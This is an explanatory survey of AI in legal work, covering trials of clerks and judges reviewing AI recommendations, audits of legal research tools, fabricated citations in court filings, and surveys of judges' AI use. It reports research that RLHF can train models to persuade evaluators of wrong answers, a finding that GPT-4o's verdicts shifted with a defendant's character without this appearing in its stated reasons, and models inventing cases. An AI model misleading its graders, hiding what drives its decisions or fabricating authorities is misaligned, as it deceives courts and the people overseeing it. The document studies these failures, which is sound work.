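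In the last stage, everyone revised their memo with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse, and the Minnesota researchers think AI sometimes replaced careful thinking. Luck could also explain the declines. A draft that scores unusually well has often benefited from some luck in the writing or grading, so its next version will tend to score lower whatever tool the student uses. Since no group revised without AI, the trial can't separate this effect from overreliance.

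### Reviewing files with cited recommendations

An experiment at Stanford comes closer to measuring how well people check AI outputs. It concerned default judgments, which courts can grant to a plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In debt collection cases in Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff are often the only people looking for mistakes. They have an average of four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average about 55 pages.

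*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) begins with an audit of 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment to companies that buy unpaid debts. The audit found that 4% had defects that should have blocked the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. Unaided human review is therefore a weak standard to compare the AI with.

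They then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relies on. The model picks out the quotes before it writes its explanation. Ordinary software searches for each quote in the original file and discards any it can't find. The reviewer can click through to the highlighted passage.

In an experiment by Worledge and colleagues, 66 law students took an 80-minute training session and then reviewed twelve real files each, with up to ten minutes per file. The researchers randomly chose which students got the assistant, and compared 204 reviews from each group with the majority view of three trained annotators. Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often, and they took 26% less time.

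| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
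| Judgment requested stays within the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The assistant alone beat the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used it did slightly better than the assistant on six of them, but Worledge and colleagues did not find this gain statistically significant. Someone who wanted to remove the human reviewer could cite these figures, since the students added at most three points to the assistant's scores.

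The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. Across the different requirements, they also accepted some wrong recommendations on files that unaided students had judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from following correct advice, as in the example of the clerk.

Most of the improvement on the date of last payment came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that unaided students rejected about 42 valid files on this ground, and students with the assistant about 23. Both groups caught nearly all of the 32 defective files. For requests that asked for more than the complaint did, the assistant helped students catch 17 of the 18 defects instead of 11, though they also rejected slightly more valid files. Some of the remaining errors may be matters of opinion, since pairs of annotators agreed on the date requirement only 88% of the time before a third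 annotator settled the disagreements.

Court staff might get different results. Many have handled hundreds of such files, while the students had just learned the task. The students also had more than twice as long per file and a checklist that the court does not normally use. They were also much more willing to reject requests. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have blocked judgment.

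People in the trial checked the AI output and still finished sooner, whereas Yuvaraj argues that the time needed to verify such output cancels out the time it saves. The savings were largest where a reviewer would otherwise have to search many pages for a fact, such as an address, because confirming a highlighted passage is much quicker than finding it. Checking whether the owners of a debt form an unbroken chain takes more reasoning, and the time saved on that requirement was not statistically significant.

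### When a judge sees a risk score

Judges who decide on bail have a harder task, because they can't look up what a defendant will do. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. This tool scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases people without a deposit if they promise to return to court.

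Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases from this experiment. Their counts show how often the judge imposed cash bail:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The judge overrode almost half of the recommendations for cash bail, but only about one in nine of those for a signature bond. Seeing the recommendation raised overall agreement with it by just 5.6 percentage points.

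To find out whether the recommendations made decisions more accurate, the researchers had to deal with the same gap as in the New York bail study: the records don't show how people would have behaved after a more lenient decision. Random assignment solves part of this problem, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well. It follows that:

reduction in unnecessary cash bail = share who got a signature bond and behaved, with the tool − the same share without the tool

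Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 people get a signature bond and behave well when the judge doesn't see the tool's recommendation, and 620 do when the judge sees it. Showing the recommendation then spares 20 people an unnecessary cash bail, though no one can identify them. The opposite mistake, giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, is easier to count because the misbehavior appears in the records.

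Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate for any of the three risks. The judge's overrides weren't reliably correct either. So the judge did not rely heavily on the tool, but was also not good at spotting its mistakes. Opacity can't be the main reason the judge missed them, since the tool is a short formula. A judge may understand exactly how a score was calculated and still be unable to tell whether it is wrong about the person in court.

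The tool would have done worse alone, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well, especially people who were not white. The open language model Llama 3, given the same information, was also harsher than the judge. In the New York simulation, by contrast, an algorithm clearly outperformed judges, but the researchers had trained it on local records and adjusted how many people it would jail. The Dane County formula had a fixed cutoff, and a more lenient one might have helped.

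The comparison between judge and tool also depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favors the judge if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crimes, it does so if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, but their finding fits the wider literature. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes from a review that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

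### Judges with a chatbot

The largest trial with working judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Its answers cite passages that the judge can open. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups: 1,197 got the assistant and six lectures on using it, 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

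The lectures strongly affected how much judges used the assistant. Judges trained on the tool each sent about 212 more prompts than judges who had no access, and those who took the general course sent about 25 more. Districts where more judges had received the tool and its training also resolved more cases. For the median district, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%.

Mehmood and colleagues checked whether the extra speed had harmed quality. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly. A GPT model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for judges who had the tool and its training, and 42% of the time for the control group. Its ratings matched the combined view of two Pakistani lawyers 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

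None of these measures shows how often a judge accepted a wrong answer. An AI grader may also score text higher if it sounds like AI, and the judges with access did submit more such text. Appeals are a doubtful measure too, because a well-written judgment may discourage the losing party from appealing even when the judgment is wrong. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence, but they will take years to accumulate.

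In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled on a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the assistant for something closer to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order without much guidance. Training on the tool led judges to use it more for summarizing and improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where a false answer is more likely and harder to detect. The trial's most useful lesson may be that it can be easier to teach people which tasks to keep away from AI than to teach them to spot its mistakes.

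### Jurors and advice from a machine

Jurors have less training than judges and no chance to try the system themselves. Experiments on laypeople have mostly tested whether they trust machines more or less than people, with conflicting results. The literature review in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions in important judicial matters as more useful than those of human experts. In another experiment, participants thought a human judge's procedure was fairer than a robot's in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing.

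Two experiments tested what mock jurors do when a judge and an AI system recommend different sentences. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis, reports that mitigating circumstances changed the sentences participants chose, but whether advice came from the judge or the AI made no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that participants considered the facts of the case and weren't swayed by advice just because it came from an AI. However, a non-significant result doesn't prove that the source of the advice has no effect.

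Choosing a criminal sentence also differs from weighing machine-generated evidence because there is no known correct sentence, so the experiments can't measure how often jurors followed bad advice. A test closer to a trial would give mock jurors a facial recognition match, false in some cases, along with other evidence about the suspect. It could then measure whether cross-examination about the system's error rate makes jurors reject false matches without also rejecting true ones.

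### Explanations that help people check

Worledge and colleagues cite studies by Bansal and colleagues (2021), Jacobs and colleagues (2021) and Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that some explanations of a system's answers made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. These explanations either showed which inputs had influenced the system, as LIME does, or gave its reasons in free-form text. But Fok and Weld (2024) and Kim and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance if they help people verify the answer.

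The difference seems to be whether the reader can check the explanation against something. Suppose a clerk uses a system that wrongly classifies a debt claim as filed in time. If the explanation is that the account history is consistent with a recent payment, she has nothing to compare it with. If the explanation quotes a bank statement dated December 4, 2022 and links to the page, she can open the page and see that the entry is a fee, not a payment. The quotation is useful even if it played no part in how the model reached its answer.

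*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 206 law students on AI highlighting, which directs readers to the original words, and AI summaries, which replace them. According to a summary by Worledge and colleagues, students who received legal complaints with AI highlighting finished 30% sooner with no measured loss of quality. Those who received only AI summaries were neither faster nor better.

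The default judgment trial does not prove that citations reduce overreliance, because no group received the recommendations without them. Checking citations can also miss errors, because the assistant retrieves either four or ten pages of the file for each requirement and quotes only from those. If a page it didn't retrieve gives a different payment date, the recommendation may be wrong even though every quotation is accurate. A clerk who checks only the highlighted passages won't find the conflict.

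### Explanations that increase trust

Explanations may also affect the people subject to a decision. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reported the results of an experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the judge had help from AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the third got no explanation.

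Describing the process and explaining the outcome both increased trust. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the description of the process and to 4.33 with the explanation of the outcome. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, more than any other factor.

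As ResponseSource describes the experiment, it compared different explanations rather than correct and incorrect rulings, so it can't show whether the participants' trust was justified. A court might still welcome the results, since people who understand a fair decision have less reason to fight it. But suppose half of the participants had lost because the court's system counted another man's arrest against them, and the explanation mentioned the arrest. A good explanation should make these people more likely to appeal and the others less likely, while one that made both groups equally content would be hiding mistakes.

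In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) distinguish two reasons to let people contest a decision: it corrects errors, and it treats the person with respect. The Dublin results suggest that an explanation can make people feel respected whether or not it helps them find an error. A general description of how the AI worked could not tell participants what had gone wrong in their own case, yet it lowered their wish to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation did. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that European law grants rights to an explanation so that people can contest decisions. A court that judged its explanations by how few people appealed would favour explanations that discourage people from contesting decisions.

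### Training a model to convince its graders

Training can make AI outputs harder to check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people approve of, so if people approve of a wrong answer, it also rewards whatever made that answer convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on question answering and programming. The researchers proposed that an imperfect reward leads a model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it is wrong. To test that explanation, they also trained a model with a perfect reward, which gave points for an answer only if it was correct and for a program only if it passed every test. The model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, its explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

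The models in that study are old, and developers now do more training with rewards that a program can check. But no program can confirm that a delay was material, so training on legal arguments will probably still depend on the approval of people, or of models that imitate them. The result also points to a risk in Volokh's proposal to accept AI opinions that persuade a panel of experts, since a panel like the study's evaluators might have preferred the more persuasive model to the more accurate one.

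One response is to give the person checking the answer help from another AI system. A critic is a model that looks for mistakes in another model's answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Lawyers will recognize the idea of relying on an opponent to point out what the other side would prefer to hide. In a debate about the oven contract, one model might cite the lost week of trade and the other the six months the contract allowed. The client could then see that the answer depends on which matters more.

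Debate works only if it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. It could fail if both models share a blind spot, such as a recent case missing from their training data, or if the better debater is defending the wrong answer. A fair test would therefore use questions with known answers and assign the stronger model to the wrong answer half the time. It would also need a comparison group that spent the same time checking sources, because a debate that helps people more than no advice may still help them less than a good set of quotations.

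### Catching mistakes that become rare

Newer models outperform the ones used in all of these trials. If today's tools make fewer mistakes, people will do better by following them, but they won't necessarily be good at catching the mistakes that remain. A model that rarely invents cases may still misread a precedent in a way that only a specialist would notice, and students who spotted an invented case in 2024 might miss such an error.

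Better tools also make overreliance harder to measure. In the default judgment trial, the assistant made about 100 wrong recommendations among the 1,428 that Worledge and colleagues compared. A student who reviewed twelve files saw 84 recommendations, of which about six were wrong on average. If a newer model were wrong only 1% of the time, the average student would see fewer than one mistake in twelve files, and the researchers would have only about 14 to study.

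A four-hour session also can't show what happens to a reviewer's attention after months of correct recommendations. A court could test this by occasionally planting a recommendation it knows to be wrong among a reviewer's ordinary files, and correcting the result before issuing any judgment. The share of planted mistakes the reviewer caught would measure how much protection human review provides with the court's own staff and current model.

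## Audits, court records and surveys of AI errors in legal work

The harm that a reviewer's missed mistakes can do depends on how many mistakes AI tools make. Auditors measure this by asking a tool questions and checking its answers against the law. Court records show which errors got past a lawyer and into a case, and surveys indicate roughly how many people use the tools.

### Research tools sold as reliable

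LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States, and both began selling AI research tools in late 2023. Like Vincent AI, the product that law students tested, these tools retrieve legal sources before writing an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

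In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic test of these claims. They publicly registered their 202 questions beforehand, so that nobody could accuse them of picking the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels.

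The researchers read every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would count as hallucinated. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

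By this definition, the three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, the highest share of the three. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. A tool can keep its hallucination rate low by declining to answer. Counting only the questions each tool did answer, more than 40% of the answers from Ask Practical Law AI were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of those from Lexis+ AI.

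Few of the errors in the study resemble the invented cases that make the news. When asked about abortion, Lexis+ AI applied a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to a real case that was still good law but described the old standard. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it described a real case that another judge had decided. Both citations were "hallucination-free" in the sense that the link worked. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because a lawyer has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the claim to see the problem.

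The questions targeted the tools' weak points, so the rates don't measure how often the tools fail in ordinary use. The tools have also changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions. Lawyers still have to check the tools' output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings by someone who had relied on a Westlaw AI tool for legal claims and admitted not checking them.

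### Audits from 2026

Newer products from the same two companies did poorly at comparing the laws of all fifty states, a job that LexisNexis says its tool cuts from weeks to minutes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct a food stamp debt from unemployment benefits. The answer key was a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile.

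Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but only half of its yes answers were right. Lexis's yes answers were right more often, but it found just 29% of the laws. A lawyer can eliminate Westlaw's false leads by reading the statutes it cites, but Lexis's shorter list gives her no sign of what is missing. Half of Lexis's answers to a set of 24 questions also changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of fifty.

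A research tool called STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped build, scored 83%. The researchers then checked the 181 cases where STARA's answer was yes and the answer key's was no. In 135 of them, the state did have the law and the government's lawyers had missed it. Correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%. The government's survey, which took experts months, was therefore right on at most about 92% of these questions, no better than STARA.

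The 92% is not comparable with the scores of the commercial tools, because Afane and colleagues fully corrected the key only for STARA. They checked all three tools on three of the forty types of question, and found that 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms were right, as were 3 of Lexis's 8. A full correction would therefore probably raise the score of Westlaw's tool a little. It could even lower the score of Lexis's tool, which would lose a point for each law that both it and the government's lawyers had missed.

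General chatbots still invent cases, and newer models don't always do it less. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as false only if no such case existed or the reference belonged to a case with another name, so they didn't count real cases cited for points they don't support.

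The share of false citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Small rates matter because a brief contains many citations. If errors occur independently,

chance of at least one false citation = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of citations)

For a brief with twenty citations, that is about 22% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one. Newer models also tend to cite more cases and less famous ones in each document. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases that an experienced lawyer might know from memory, but the same lawyer would have to look up many of the cases that GPT-4o cites.

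These figures show that a lawyer can't assume an upgrade will stop a model from inventing cases. They don't show how often the latest models do so, because GPT-5.1 is now a year old. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes fast, and that each tests particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. A lawyer buying a research tool today will probably find no independent error rate for that version.

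### Writing a judgment and deciding an appeal

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its members qualify by passing a state exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues gave this exam to three language models (*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, 2025). The models had the same time limits as human candidates and saw the questions only when the exam began, but unlike the humans, they could search legislation and past rulings. Each model took a multiple-choice test and then wrote a judgment in a practice case. The official exam committee decided what counted as correct, using its normal marking scheme. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the judgments, and gave it the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

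| Model | Marks from the committee (out of 100) | Marks from GPT-4o (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave all three models zero out of 30 points, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. This is a reason for caution about using one model to check another's legal work.

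Karp and colleagues report that factual correctness averaged 72% across the models, while legal reasoning fell below 40%. The 72% figure seems to refer to the multiple-choice test, because the committee gave the written judgments only 4 to 8 points out of 30 for their analysis of the facts. The models were much better at routine checks with a definite answer. In a separate test on 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 98.6% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body.

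GPT-4.1's judgment looked almost like a professional's, and even the committee found the drafts convincing at first glance. One member said that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that the case did not contain and cited unrelated rulings to support its reasoning. The committee worried that inexperienced lawyers would not read carefully enough to notice such errors.

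The committee knew that machines had written the texts, because secrecy rules prevented blind marking. Its members said the work was so far below human standards that knowing this made no difference, but biased markers would probably say the same. Newer models might also do much better than these three.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a task that suited it better. They repeated an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction, adapted from a real case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether someone who supplies an army that commits atrocities is guilty only if the help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversal. The experiment also varied the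 defendant, who either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal, although in principle only the precedent should have affected the decision.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The precedent significantly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not, while the reverse was true for the judges. When the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 40% of the time for the judges.

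The precedent in the experiment was persuasive but not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it, and Posner and Saran acknowledge that no objective standard shows whether GPT-4o or the judges decided better. They lean toward the judges because GPT-4o behaved much like law students who had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment, and few people would appoint students as judges. But that reasoning holds only if the judges' experience led them to better decisions in this case, which the experiment can't show.

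None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, even though it apparently influenced them. A lawyer reading their opinions would be no more likely to find that influence than the associate was to find the partner's remark in the model's chain of thought. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar, its verdicts also changed with the defendant's character, but this influence never appeared in its reasons. Posner and Saran found it by running the model again with the other defendant.

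The models did not follow precedent reliably either. Of 14 reruns, most of them with other models, 12 produced decisions closer to the students' than to the judges', but GPT-4.1, at one setting, tended to decide against precedent.

The American and Polish results probably differ largely because the tasks were different. GPT-4o received the statute, the precedent and both sides' arguments, and had to choose between two outcomes. In the Polish exam, the models had to identify the relevant provisions and base a judgment on them, and the committee gave more weight to the reasoning than to the result. A court that wants to use a model as a judge needs it to find and apply the relevant law as well as choose between outcomes.

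### Fabricated citations in court

The best-known failure occurred in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline in New York. His lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. American courts still quote his remark that relying on fake opinions is "an abuse of the adversary system".

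The leading English case is *Ayinde*, which the High Court in London decided in June 2025. A barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In a second case heard at the same time, 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

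The problem continued after both judgments. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. Of these, 1,264 were from 2026, or more than four a day. Liu and colleagues had combined their own research with other public datasets and counted over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. They quote an Indiana court that imposed a tougher penalty because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

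Some of Liu and colleagues' data comes from Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris who keeps the best-known database of such cases. Charlotin collects decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI made up. The database doesn't include fake citations that no judge wrote about.

Many of the people who cite AI-fabricated cases in court have no lawyer. They have the most to gain from AI, but they often don't know that it can invent cases, and they lack subscriptions to the databases they would need to check. Lawyers have less excuse, and some blame a shortage of time. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that hallucinations also turned up in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

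### Errors in judges' own rulings

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained similar errors. Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an entire opinion in a securities case. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) lists the opinion's errors as fabricated quotations, mischaracterized rulings, an apparently nonexistent case and statements wrongly attributed to the defendants. Gultekin-Várkonyi credits the judge with detecting the errors, but a lawyer in the case pointed them out in a letter. Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs. The original order named the wrong parties and quoted words that the law did not contain.

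Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who published them that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each said the court had issued the document before the usual review. The errors show that a rule against AI and a routine of checking citations can both fail in a judge's chambers, but not whether the judges could have spotted the errors in review.

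The South African case *FJL v TGO* raised the question of what follows if a judge lets AI make the decision. It began as a dispute between separated parents about whether their two children should move from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge decided that the children should stay, then ordered that they remain there while the father sought permission to appeal. The father challenged this second order before a full court of three High Court judges, which ruled against him at the end of July 2026.

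Justice Ingrid Opperman, one of the three, then discussed 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's judgment, as Dario Milo, a partner at the law firm Webber Wentzel, recounts in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026). They included wrong citations, inaccurate quotations and a case that does not exist. She considered AI the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council so that it could investigate possible misconduct.

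Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court. Opperman reasoned that the court would have violated this right if "the true decision-maker was a machine". She said that a judgment has to reflect the judge's own considered view and that "judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent". Opperman did not need these remarks to decide where the children should go to school, so they may persuade later courts but do not bind them. Milo nevertheless calls the judgment the leading discussion of the subject in the common law world.

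Using AI for help is different from letting it decide. Milo, an arbitrator's assistant, wrote the first draft of an arbitration award, and the losing party argued that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to him. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. It held that the parties had agreed to the assistant's role, and that the question was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. By the same principle, a judge could let AI do research, summarize documents and perhaps help with drafting, if she verifies the output and decides the case herself.

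This test is hard to apply from outside, because a false citation is evidence of careless checking but much weaker evidence of who made the decision. The acting judge's errors raised suspicion because one of the cited cases did not exist. Milo mentions a similar decision in Quebec, where a court reportedly set aside an arbitrator's award after finding invented authorities in it. But a judge who had thought hard about a case could still let in an invented citation while using AI to polish the text. If a judge adopted a model's decision without thinking and every citation was real, the parties would have no reason to suspect it.

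### Errors that leave no trace

Statistics drawn from court records have the same weakness, because the records contain mainly the errors that are easiest to catch. Suppose the supplier in the oven dispute sues the bakery, and the supplier's lawyer files an AI-written brief with three mistakes. The first is an invented case. The second is a wrong description of a real case. According to the brief, the court excused a three-week delay, but in fact the buyer had agreed to the new date. The third is the omission of a recent appeal decision that favors the bakery.

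The bakery's lawyer types the invented case into a database, finds nothing, and tells the judge. To find the second mistake, she has to read the decision closely enough to notice why the court excused the delay. The third mistake is an omitted decision, so she will find it only if she does the research herself. If her own AI tool misses it too, the court may never hear of it. The first mistake would probably end up in a tracker, while the other two could change the result of the case without anyone blaming AI.

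*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for this reason that tests should look beyond invented cases, which are only the simplest failure. It says they should check whether an authority supports the particular claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings, and whether the model left out an authority that it should have mentioned. The audits by Magesh and by Afane check some of this, and they found high rates of errors that the trackers would mostly miss.

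Nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI, either. The 2,203 matters in the tracker would amount to about one in 90 if there have been 200,000 such filings, and about one in 9,000 if there have been 20 million. The rise in cases could mean that AI makes more mistakes, that more people use it, or that judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for errors. Liu and colleagues' experiment helps a little because it measured the models directly, but it can't show how many of the false citations lawyers removed before filing.

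A random audit would give a better answer. A court could pick 1,000 filings at random, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and have someone check every citation. At twenty citations per filing and six minutes per citation, this would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one lawyer's time. The sample should include filings from before 2022, because people made mistakes then too. Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation from 2009, and their software found several errors in briefs filed before language models were in use.

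### How many judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), has the best figures on AI use by American judges. In December 2025 they sent a short survey to 502 federal judges chosen at random from 1,738, and 112 answered. Of these, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

Legal research was the most common use of AI. Thirty percent of the judges said they used AI for it themselves, and about 40% said others in their chambers did. The judges preferred tools made for lawyers, such as Westlaw's, to general chatbots. This preference is sensible because those tools work from real legal sources, but it also means the judges mostly rely on tools whose errors involve real cases and are harder to spot.

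About 46% of the judges surveyed said their court administration had not offered any training on AI, and another 16% weren't sure. When courts did offer it, three out of four judges attended. About a third of judges allow their staff to use AI, a fifth prohibit it, 18% discourage it without a formal ban, and 24% have no official policy.

With 112 answers, the 61.6% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The 390 judges who didn't reply are a bigger source of doubt. The share in the full sample would be 14% if none of them had used AI and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, or those who use it may have preferred not to say so. The results for appeal judges mean very little because only six replied.

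There is much less information on how lawyers check what AI gives them. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) combines a survey of 380 law students in India on their checking habits with a test of how well models estimate their own reliability. The models were badly overconfident about Indian law. The paper concludes that telling people to keep a "human in the loop" isn't enough, and recommends teaching them to research adversarially instead, by looking for faults in the model's answer. But students' accounts of their own habits are a poor guide to what lawyers do close to a deadline. A law firm could find out more by recording how often its lawyers open the sources that a research tool cites.

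### The duty to verify, and software that might help

Lawyers had to verify their citations long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and believes that existing law, or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. This duty applies whether a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the draft.

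The American Bar Association applied its model rules of conduct to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion says that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts may not have to reread every contract it summarizes. But lawyers must review the analysis and citations in court filings and correct any errors. The State Bar of California has proposed going further by amending its rule on candor to the court to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

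None of this fully covers the missing case in the oven dispute. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to tell the court about binding authority that directly contradicts her position, if the other side hasn't mentioned it. The rule covers only authority she knows about, so she hasn't broken it if her research tool never showed her the decision. A client who lost as a result might still accuse her of incompetence.

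When the lawyer who files a brief doesn't check it, checking falls to the opposing lawyer, the judge and the judge's clerks. California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinated output. Most citation checking is still manual, and Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could take over some of it. They built a set of 1,300 passages, most of them from real appeal briefs, with 4,499 citations. About a quarter of the citations contained an error, usually one the researchers planted. They then tested several models on finding the errors using legal databases.

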